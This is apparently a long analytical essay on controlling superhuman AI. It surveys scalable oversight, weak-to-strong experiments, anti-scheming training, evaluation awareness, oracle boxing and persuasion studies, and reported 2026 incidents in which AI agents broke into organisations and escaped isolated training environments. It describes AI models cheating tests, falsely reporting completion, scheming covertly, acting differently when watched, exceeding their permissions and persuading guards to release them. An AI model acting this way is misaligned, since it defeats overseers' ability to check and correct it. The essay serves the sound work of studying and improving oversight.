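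Yampolskiy's account of the kinds of control is more troubling. A passenger tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, it halts in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over when that is safe. Under aligned control, it works out that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an instruction, and takes the passenger to the gym because it judges that exercise would do them good. Each step is more useful to a passenger who gives poor orders, but leaves more of the decision to the car. Yampolskiy concludes that no point on this range gives people both safety and control. That is too strong for a car, because its passenger would normally be happy with implicit or aligned control and can complain about delegated control. It is harder to dismiss for a system that knows much more than its owners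 about what their instructions will lead to, because they would have trouble telling aligned control from delegated control.

Yampolskiy also argues that the burden of proof lies with the developers, because nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence and the stakes are too high to assume they can. This argument doesn't depend on any of the impossibility results, and it is the strongest part of his case. It would be unreasonable to demand a mathematical proof of safety, which nobody has for aircraft either. But aircraft makers have measured failure rates from very similar machines, and no developer yet has comparable evidence for a system more capable than the people testing it.

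## What tests on today's systems can show

Developers have plenty of evidence about systems less capable than their testers, so researchers use present-day systems to try out mechanisms they hope will work on stronger successors. The case for this is that the successors will probably come from much the same training methods, some predicted failures already occur, and somebody can usually notice and correct a mistake before it does lasting harm.

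Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour, largely by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. If they build the next few generations the same way, faults caused by the method should recur, and some of the fixes should keep working. But Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that nobody yet knows how people will build superhuman models, which might learn in qualitatively different ways from today's.

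The claim about failures has become much easier to defend. In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, published on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compared safety research to studying human medicine on lab mice. Systems at the time showed little sign of deceiving their supervisors, so researchers could hardly study how to prevent it. Now they can, because recent models show some of this behavior. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own figures for two of them. Given coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Most such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

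The case is weakest in its assumption that mistakes can be corrected. That is true of most experiments, despite incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not be true of the decision that the experiments are supposed to inform. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, observe that science usually recovers from bad judgement by trying again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. A developer that is wrong about whether a powerful system is safe may not have 18 years to correct itself, because it may release the system before anybody finds the error.

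### People supervising a model that knows more than they do

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could get reliable answers from a model that was more knowledgeable than they were but often wrong. They used a design called sandwiching, which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed. The experimenters pick a task at which the model is better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to make the model perform reliably without help from the experts, who mark the result at the end.

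Cotra's example was medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one doctor has read, but also on a great deal of outdated and debunked material. People with no medical training have to get only the sound advice out of it. Everyone would be in their position with a superhuman system, but in this test a doctor can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

The trial version was simpler, with multiple-choice questions and an answer key in place of the experts. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories of around 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes for each question. Participants could ask a chat assistant anything they liked.

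| Who answered | Exam questions correct | Timed reading questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with the model, votes pooled by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model scored about ten points higher than the model's best result and far higher than people working alone. Participants learned to trust the model's facts but not its arithmetic, to restart the conversation when they suspected an error, and to ask about each possible answer separately. On the reading questions, they asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the story.

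That last trick shows why the method worked. Participants couldn't read the story in five minutes, but they could find a sentence in it, so they could get part of the answer themselves. The assistant also wasn't trying to mislead anyone. If anything, it was too deferential and sometimes went along with a participant's misunderstanding.

The participants' confidence is more worrying than their accuracy. With the assistant's help, their average confidence on the exam questions rose from 54% to 80%. When the pooled vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, the answer was right only 81% of the time. An overseer who feels nearly certain of wrong answers has little reason to check them.

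The trial was also small, with 100 questions per condition, and its design favored the participants. Bowman and colleagues left out the best performer on each task, because both had beaten the model without help and so weren't in the position the experiment was meant to study. They also showed participants the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which tricks worked. Nobody could give such answers to people overseeing a superhuman system. Sandwiching needs someone who knows more than the model, and in mathematics such people are already getting hard to find.

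### A weak model training a stronger one

Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human overseer with a weak model. This makes experiments quick and lets researchers choose how large the gap is. They trained a small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They then calculated how much of the difference the weak labels had recovered:

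performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) ÷ (ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the small model's accuracy, "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct answers, and "weak-to-strong" is the large model's accuracy after training on the small model's labels. If these are 60%, 90% and 75%, the gap is 30 points, training on the weak labels recovers 15 of them, and the score is 15 ÷ 30 = 0.5. A large model no more accurate than the small one would score 0. One that fell to 57% would score −0.1, which the version of the formula in *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) raises to 0. Because the measure is relative, a model can score 0.5 and still make many errors. The large model in this example gets a quarter of its answers wrong, compared with a tenth after training on correct answers.

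A student model can outperform its teacher because the teacher doesn't have to supply the ability. The student may already represent, from its earlier training, whether a sentence is positive or a line of reasoning is valid, so the teacher's labels only have to indicate which of its many representations to use. The danger is that the student learns to predict the teacher's answers instead, including the wrong ones.

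Both things happened, to different degrees in different tasks. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the median recovery was about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when the researchers added a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels. In chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% of the gap when it was small, and almost none when the teacher was very weak. In reward modelling, they usually recovered about 10%.

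The method worked worst on reward modelling, and this result matters most for control because reward modelling is the task closest to how people steer these systems. A reward model learns to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use it to train their assistants. Burns and colleagues conclude that training on human feedback will probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

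They also found that when the student was much more capable than the teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it picked up the teacher's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment recovered another 15 percentage points of the performance gap on the language tasks, but finding that moment required the correct answers, which people supervising a system beyond their own ability wouldn't have.

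Burns and colleagues give two more reasons why their setup is probably too easy. Future systems will be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human errors more easily than these students copied a small model's errors. The students had also learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, and no such text exists for abilities that people lack. In an experiment with image models, the student far outperformed a weak teacher without having seen any labels in its earlier training. This partly addresses the second worry, though people can do those image tasks too.

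### What automated researchers added in 2026

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for better methods for the same problem, using two small open-weight models. Two of the researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a set of chat preferences. After five more days, the agents had recovered 0.97 of it, at a cost of about $18,000.

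That number is too high, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring and so partly fitted their methods to the test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports how two of the best methods did on new tasks. The better one recovered 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The other recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the agents' leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training set-up, the gain was half a point, which could easily have been chance. They suspect that they applied it badly, but the agents had also been exploiting features of the particular models and data they were given. This is a small example of the testbed problem, since the method had looked almost perfect on the pair of models used to develop it.

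The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted. The researchers caught and disqualified these attempts, but they had the correct answers and could understand what the agents had done.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried to reduce ten specific kinds of bad behaviour in small open-weight models, including deception, seeking power by harmful or hidden means, revealing personal information, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief). Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and had about half an hour on one chip to try it. The method could not simply copy a stronger model's behaviour.

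The scoring was strict. For each failure, the agents had to improve the model's results on three to five benchmarks. On each one, they closed some share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour, and their score was the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 81% of the gap on one benchmark and 1% on another would score 9% (the square root of 0.81 × 0.01), compared with an ordinary average of 41%. Methods that damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

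In all ten cases, the top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. It also did better in almost every comparison using Petri, a tool that audits models through multi-turn conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The methods also improved models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. However, when agents worked with only one benchmark, their improvements did not carry over to others, so much of this success depended on people choosing a varied set of tests.

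Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the human researchers had up to eight hours to write one proposal and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

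In the last experiment, which was the closest to the control problem, Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. A weaker system had improved the behavior of a stronger one, in a commercial model as well as in small research models.

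But Sonnet 5 was improving the same Petri score that the researchers used to judge the result, so the trial had no independent measure of success. The early version had already received some training for good behaviour. The two models were only two points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so the trial covered a very small capability gap. Chen and colleagues did not test whether any of the gains last through long training on other tasks.

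They describe the failures they worked on as well characterised, meaning that people had already identified them and built tests for them. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about judgements that no benchmark settles, such as whether a hundred encouraging experiments add up to a safe system. Suppose ten tests each have a 10% chance of missing a certain flaw. All ten will miss it once in ten billion cases if the tests are independent, but could miss it one time in ten if they share a blind spot. AI systems that share training data and methods may well share blind spots. Training also rewards AI systems that do research for work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice, which could happen even if no system is trying to deceive anybody.

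### When the system recognises the test

A behavioural test is less useful if the system can tell it is being tested. Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who won seven Tours de France while hiding his doping. If training makes a system look more honest, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which Apollo Research and OpenAI published in September 2025, describes tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that a system's developers didn't intend. The researchers taught two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming before they acted. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The training had covered only one type of covert behaviour,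 so the improvement had spread to others. OpenAI reported that rare but serious failures remained.

Meanwhile, the models wrote more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test. The rate rose from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. When the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning or inserted them, the rate of covert actions changed, so evaluation awareness caused some of the apparent improvement.

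Increased suspicion of being tested probably wasn't responsible for most of the drop in o3's covert actions. The rate of covert actions fell by 12.6 percentage points, while the rate of remarks about being tested rose by only 2.2 points. Even if every additional remark prevented a covert action, most of the drop would need another explanation. However, this calculation counts only the suspicions that a model writes down, and nobody knows how many go unwritten.

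Evaluation awareness also rises without any safety training. It went from 2% to 20.6% in a separate OpenAI training run that aimed only to improve ability, probably because recognising the situation one is in helps with most tasks. Tests of behaviour may therefore become less informative as systems improve. To counter this, developers first have to notice the awareness. They can then make tests more realistic, or reject training methods that increase awareness, as Chen and colleagues did in their work on Opus 4.8.

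Most of this evidence comes from reading what models write while they reason. OpenAI acknowledges that the results of the scheming study depend on being able to read and trust that reasoning. Much of Chen and colleagues' evidence about cheating depends on this too. Their monitors read the agents' reasoning and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). The cheating was mostly agents resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and several had stated their intentions openly. The researchers add that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so the 2.4% rate is weak evidence about agents that were.

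A system's monitorability is how well overseers can tell from its outputs and written reasoning what it is doing and why. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A less monitorable model does not necessarily behave worse, but a low count of bad behaviour is weaker evidence of good behaviour when testers can see less. A developer that compares two generations of models by counting what its monitors catch could therefore mistake lower monitorability for better behaviour.

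### Before and after a system could take over

Better tests might catch a system that behaves well only because someone is watching. A more fundamental objection applies even if the tests are honest and the results accurate. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superintelligence with present methods, make this objection in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers must align a system before it can kill them or resist correction, and that the alignment must still hold once it can. Developers can safely run tests only before that point.

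Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who is thinking of making a colleague, Bob, the dictator of their country, and who first tries him out as mock dictator of a small town. Bob behaves impeccably, but the townspeople are watching him and could still beat him up and deny him the real job. He never has the option of ordering an army to intimidate parliament, so the trial shows little about what he would do if he commanded one, even if he sincerely expects to behave well.

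Karnofsky makes the same point with King Lear, who divides his kingdom according to how well his daughters flatter him and learns what two of them think of him only after he has given it to them. Bostrom calls the corresponding danger in AI the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough. Such a system behaves well because it is weak, so testing it more often at that stage would not show how it will behave when it is strong.

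Developers could try to trick a system into believing it had the means to take over, then watch what it did. But a system that falls for this is less capable than one that would see through it, and believing it has a weapon differs from having built one. Reading the system's internal workings might help, if researchers had a good theory of how its thinking would change once it really could take over. But nobody could test that theory under those conditions either. Karnofsky compares this problem with the Volkswagen engines that controlled their emissions in the laboratory and produced up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide on the road. Regulators could measure a car on the road, but they could not reasonably give an AI system a real chance to disempower everyone to see whether it took it.

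Earlier evidence is still useful, although the objection is correct about what developers can test directly. Yudkowsky and Soares use Newton's mechanics, which fails at speeds near that of light, to show how an enormously successful theory can fail in new conditions. The example also shows that such a theory can get a great deal right first, and that there may be warning signs of where it fails. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit didn't quite match Newton's predictions long before Einstein explained why. An engineer who couldn't explain the mismatch could still rely on Newton's mechanics to build bridges, but had reason to be careful about applying it at extreme speeds.

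The line between before and after may also be less sharp than the example of Bob suggests. Present systems can't take over a country, but they sometimes get real opportunities to exceed their permissions, as in the July 2026 incident, and researchers can see what they do. These cases give some evidence about how systems behave when the opportunity is real but the stakes are low. They wouldn't reveal a system that was waiting for a much better opportunity.

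### Small steps, if there is time for them

If the jump from testing to reality is too large, developers can try to divide it into smaller ones. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues examine, people first become confident that one generation of AI isn't scheming, then use it to study and align the next, in a chain like the one Engels and colleagues modelled. Each new system has an overseer not much less capable than itself and works in conditions only a little different from its predecessor's.

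The experiments support this in some settings. In chess, Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weak teacher and the strongest student, and the student learned considerably more than it did from the weak teacher directly. The same method brought only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling, where students recovered little even across small gaps. Small steps help when the size of the gap causes the trouble. In the trial with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, a small step went fairly well, which is encouraging, but the trial covered only one step. A chain of steps also passes on any mistake that an earlier overseer missed.

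All of this assumes that capability rises slowly enough for developers to take the steps. *The Problem* (2024), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, gives Go as a counterexample. Within about a year, programs went from never having beaten even the weakest human professionals in a match to never losing one to the strongest. That left hardly any time for a generation of programs at the level of a good professional. Go is a poor model for most work, because a program can play millions of games against itself and every game has a clear winner. But software and mathematics also allow quick, reliable scoring.

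Even if each new system is only slightly more capable than the last, systems may arrive too quickly for developers to learn from each one. Karnofsky expected the lab mice problem to be temporary, because people could study dangerous behaviour directly once systems showed it, but he worried that companies might by then be moving too fast to learn much. Suppose a fault appears only after six months of ordinary use. If progress became ten times faster, as Chan and colleagues think possible, developers would notice the fault only after advances that would now take five years. By then, systems with the same fault might have built several generations of successors.

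Safety research could speed up too, but perhaps by less. The agents in the ten-failure experiments could test an idea in about half an hour, but Chen and colleagues expect more serious failures to appear only when an agent works for days, and sometimes only in a few of many long runs. Capability is easier to measure, so they worry that alignment will improve more slowly, even with AI systems working on both. The small-steps reply therefore depends on developers waiting at each step until they understand the system they have, and the faster the pace, the more progress they give up by waiting.

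### Which results should carry over

A test result is most likely to hold for stronger systems if it rested on facts rather than the tester's judgement, and if the system had nothing to gain by behaving differently in the test. For example, a computer-checked proof is just as valid when its author is cleverer than its reader. Evidence that a training method can produce a particular fault is also fairly likely to hold. If agents game their scores when the scoring allows it, a stronger agent trained the same way will have the same incentive and more ways to act on it.

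A test that finds no cheating is weaker evidence than one that finds some, because the testers may have missed it, and this becomes more likely as the system becomes more capable than they are. The same problem affects every count of bad behaviour that depends on people or weaker models reading a system's reasoning. It also affects the disqualified entries in the automated research, because the researchers could throw out only the tricks they understood.

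The weak-to-strong finding that a student model can outdo its teacher is probably durable, since it has held for many models and tasks. The percentages are not, because they varied so much across tasks and pairs of models.

Developers can check part of this now by keeping the system the same and giving the overseer's job to a weaker model, or to people with less time or knowledge. Burns and colleagues suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the strongest current models. If a safety method works about as well with the weaker overseer, it probably doesn't depend much on the overseer's ability. If it works only with the stronger one, developers should expect it to fail as systems become more capable than their overseers. This test wouldn't reveal a treacherous turn, because a system waiting for a real opportunity would behave just as well under a weak overseer.

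## Limits on what the system can reach

Limiting what a system can access is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to find out the system's goals. Even a system that would cause harm at the first real opportunity can do little if nobody gives it one.

A small firm that uses an AI system to handle its bills decides which records the system can read, which programs it can run and which other computers it can contact. The firm also decides whether the system can operate a warehouse robot, if there is one, and whether it may pay bills or only prepare payments for someone to approve. Security engineers have a standard rule for such decisions, called least privilege, which is to give each program or person only the access that the task needs. For the bills, this might mean letting the system read invoices and orders and draft payments to existing suppliers, but not add suppliers, look up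 salaries or browse the web.

The rule limits the damage from mistakes as well as from bad intentions. A system that misreads an invoice can draft one wrong payment, but it can't empty the account. To apply the rule, though, somebody has to know in advance what the task needs. Paying bills is a narrow job, but finding out why sales fell last spring could require almost any record the firm has, along with the news and its competitors' prices. The more people rely on a system to work out how to do a job, the less precisely they can say what access it should have, and the easier it is to grant too much.

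### An AI that only answers questions

The strictest limit allows the system only to answer questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) calls such a system an oracle AI. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a confined machine that has no limbs or other way to move things and that people consult only through text messages. It might sit in a metal cage inside a concrete bunker.

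An oracle has several advantages over a system that acts. It can't manufacture anything unless somebody does it on the oracle's behalf. Simple physical barriers also work well against it, because a clever system might open a sophisticated electronic lock but can't break through a wall without a body. A safe oracle should also be much easier to specify than a machine that runs things by itself. People who disagree about politics or religion could still agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately, but they would never agree on the values of a machine that ran things.

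The main difficulty in limiting a system's reach is that its answers are useful only if people act on them. When a doctor prescribes what the system recommends or an engineer builds what it designs, it influences the world through them, and stricter isolation doesn't prevent this. The system might argue for its release, design a machine with a hidden flaw, or push policy in one direction over thousands of answers that each look sensible. Even without deceiving anyone, it could become so important to the economy that nobody dares to switch it off.

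Yudkowsky tested the first of these possibilities by playing the part of a boxed AI. The gatekeepers talked to him by text and would each receive $10 if they kept him in. Three out of five let him out. Five games with $10 at stake in each prove little about professionals guarding something dangerous, but Yudkowsky could also argue only as well as a human.

The companion paper suggests several ways to narrow the channel that remains. The overseers could allow only three answers, "yes", "no" and "undetermined", so that an attempt to manipulate them would take much longer. The system could still convey a lot, since 20 such answers are enough to pick out any one of about 3.5 billion messages. The overseers could also reset the system after each question so that it can't carry a plan over to the next. Or they could put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that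 a lie would go undetected only if every oracle happened to choose the same one.

They could also check a random sample of answers. If 1,000 randomly chosen answers all turn out to be right, the overseers can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 of all its answers are wrong. They have to choose the sample after the oracle has answered, or it might lie only where it expected no check. But this works only for questions that people could answer themselves, given enough time, and the reason for building a superintelligent oracle is to answer questions they couldn't. A low error rate is also not enough if one bad answer could be disastrous, because checking 1,000 answers out of a million has only a one in 1,000 chance of catching a single bad one.

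Whether a question-answering system picks up aims beyond the answer depends on how people train it, and containment can't settle that. Some people doubt that such a system, called an oracle, would be as passive as it sounds. The Alignment Forum's entry *Oracle AI* describes the objection that wrong beliefs vastly outnumber correct ones, so any system that arrives at the correct ones must be selecting for them, which already amounts to pursuing a goal. This is true as far as it goes, but a chess program selects good moves without trying to get anything from the people watching.

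### How far a conversation can move people

In 2012 nobody could say how persuasive a machine would be. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) now provides good evidence, at least for written conversation. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten positions on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and measured each effect against a non-political chat.

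| Who did the persuading | Average shift towards the position, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| The best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, helped choose the issues and had three weeks' notice. They were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, returning debaters spent another eight hours practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with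 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information they provide. They wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human message length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart.

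In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6p, and Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3p.

These effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. The AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

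The results support the old proposal to restrict an oracle's output, since slowing the AI down removed its lead. But the slowed AI still did as well as coached champions, and restricting an oracle's output makes it less able to tell people many things they didn't know, which is why they want one. The fading of the AI's persuasive effect doesn't help much if a guard has already let the oracle out, because changing his mind later won't undo the release.

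The evidence is also indirect. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers about questions in which they had little at stake, and nobody tried to talk a trained guard into breaking a rule. Guards can follow a procedure that doesn't depend on their opinion. A bank clerk convinced that a transfer is fine still can't make it if a colleague has to approve it separately after confirming the request by telephone. A system would have to persuade both clerks before any money moved, though both can be fooled, especially if the same argument reaches them both.

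### Intelligence, knowledge and access

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes a general case for barriers of this kind. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, writes the impact of a system as

impact = IKC + KC + C

I is intelligence, K is knowledge relevant to the task, and C is the range of actions the system can carry out with its permissions, tools and physical access. Luuk calls C "control", but "access" is clearer because he means the system's command over the world, not people's control of the system. Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. The first term covers discoveries, which require all three. The second covers following known procedures, which requires knowledge and access but no great intelligence. The last covers impact that comes from access alone, as when a ruler of ordinary ability inherits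 an autocratic state and ruins it.

If all three quantities are 1, the total is 3. Halving intelligence reduces it to 2.5, halving knowledge to 2, and halving access to 1.5. With no access, the total is zero however clever the system is. Luuk doesn't present the formula as a measured law, and the ranking follows from how he wrote it, with C in every term. The formula leaves out how the quantities affect each other over time. A clever system might increase its own access, and the value of a barrier depends on how hard that is.

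His more interesting argument is about knowledge, which he defines as only what a system can read with its initial access, without running experiments or breaking into other systems. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein, but he could not have discovered relativity because he lacked two thousand years of mathematics and observations. A superintelligence would start from what people know today, and it would have to run experiments to go much further in the physical sciences. For example, making a candidate drug takes days or weeks, testing its toxicity takes weeks or months, and clinical trials take years. On this view, people can slow a system down by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training data and the documents it can read, as well as by limiting what it can do.

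To estimate how much extra intelligence is worth, Luuk considers an agent choosing which of many ideas to test next. A proportion r of the ideas would lead to progress. With probability β the agent picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

A strong agent, with β = 0.9, has the largest advantage over an ordinary one, with β = 0.1, when productive ideas are rare. If one idea in ten is productive, the strong agent succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the ordinary agent with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the strong agent is about 4.8 times as fast. If half of the ideas are productive, it is only about 1.7 times as fast, because guessing often works. As r, the share of productive ideas, approaches zero, guessing stops working and the advantage approaches its upper limit of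 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9 times.

Luuk then ran a simulation. The agents had 100 real hypotheses, mixed with 900 that led nowhere, and they could test some of the real ones only after confirming others. They began with a tenth of the real ones confirmed. A test took one unit of time in the digital version and 100 in the physical version. In some runs, ten of the most important steps also required authorisation, which made them take 20 times as long in the digital version and five times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time each agent took to make all the progress it could.

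| Setting | Ordinary agent | Strong agent | Advantage of the strong agent | Its lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, no authorisation | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 times | 79.8 |
| Digital, with authorisation | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 times | 94.5 |
| Physical, no authorisation | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 times | 7,774 |
| Physical, with authorisation | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 times | 8,247 |

Luuk concludes that authorisation holds back superintelligent systems disproportionately, since it cut the digital advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8. The ratio did fall, but any similar wait has this effect. If one traveller needs 10 minutes to reach the airport and another needs 90, a 40-minute queue at security cuts the ratio of their journey times from 9 to 2.6, but the difference is still 80 minutes. In the simulation, the strong agent's lead grew from about 80 units of time to about 95, which may matter more if two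 rivals are racing. For overseers, it is more useful to compare the strong agent with and without authorisation. It took almost five times as long with authorisation, and somebody could use that time to notice what it was doing.

These limits work only if the barriers hold. In the simulation, no agent can skip an authorisation step or forge an approval. Luuk considers the opposite assumption, that every complex system has a flaw that leads to its most important controls and that a superintelligence would find it. He accepts that, if so, limiting access would be futile and people could rely only on the superintelligence's aims. But he replies that it would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before anyone responded. How likely that is depends on the design of the particular system it attacks. Alfonseca and colleagues' proof doesn't settle whether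 the barriers would hold either, because it is about predicting harm, not getting through a barrier.

The simulation also assumes that a test takes the same time however clever the agent is. Luuk calls this his model's strongest structural commitment and admits that better instruments could make later tests much quicker. He points out that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012, so confirmation can be slow even when the reasoning is good. But people sometimes act on a theory before it is confirmed, and so could a machine, especially one that can tolerate a few failures.

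The simulation also assumes, less obviously, that intelligence only changes the order in which an agent tests a fixed list of ideas. All the agents end up with about the same discoveries, some sooner than others. None of them comes up with an idea that wasn't on the list, although this is one of the main things people expect a superintelligence to do. The limit of nine also depends on the chosen numbers. If the ordinary agent had a β of 0.001, the limit would be 900. The work is a single preprint, and Luuk says that the simulation illustrates his assumptions and is not an empirical model of deployed systems. Despite these objections, if a fast system really has to wait, it can't make up the lost time by being clever.

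Luuk says his case is weakest in purely digital settings, where trial and error runs at machine speed and no step requires anyone to be physically present. He recommends putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or the approval of several people. All the breaches that developers reported in 2026 happened on computers, where his model offers the least protection.

### The breaches of 2026

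The largest was the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, from 11 to 13 July 2026. METR found that the OpenAI agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the 1,200 or so agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). Barriers that delay a system by a day or two are of little use if its overseers take a week to notice a problem.

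Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic said it had misconfigured the evaluations. It later halted its external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had also probed US government websites over the summer, which is less serious than breaking in.

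To keep its most advanced models off the live internet during training, OpenAI had built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages where agents can learn to browse, search and use applications. On 20 September a model got out through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped its frontier training and restarted it on 1 October, according to its 23 October statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026).

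In its October announcement, OpenAI made the isolation a standing policy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents can still use browsers and programming tools, but only in an environment with no connection to the live internet, and they may communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI plans to keep these restrictions until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but does not specify which safeguards would be enough. Anthropic began restricting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before the announcement, according to a Greek news report, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

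OpenAI also had teams of its own agents search the new arrangement for weaknesses. They found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding from the monitors, but they did find ways out of the compartments that isolate agents from the machines they run on, and a way to communicate without permission. OpenAI says it has strengthened its defences against these weaknesses, and it has set aside computing power to keep searching. The result is encouraging, but there may still be a route to the internet that is difficult to use, or one that the monitors would detect only after an agent had used it. A more capable agent may also find weaknesses that these agents missed.

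### Bad configuration or growing ability

The more reassuring of two ways to interpret these cases is that people made ordinary mistakes in setting up their computers and can correct them. Anthropic's evaluations and the escape of 20 September both involved configuration errors. If these errors were the whole problem, security teams would know how to fix it with more careful engineering, and we would learn little about superintelligence from these cases.

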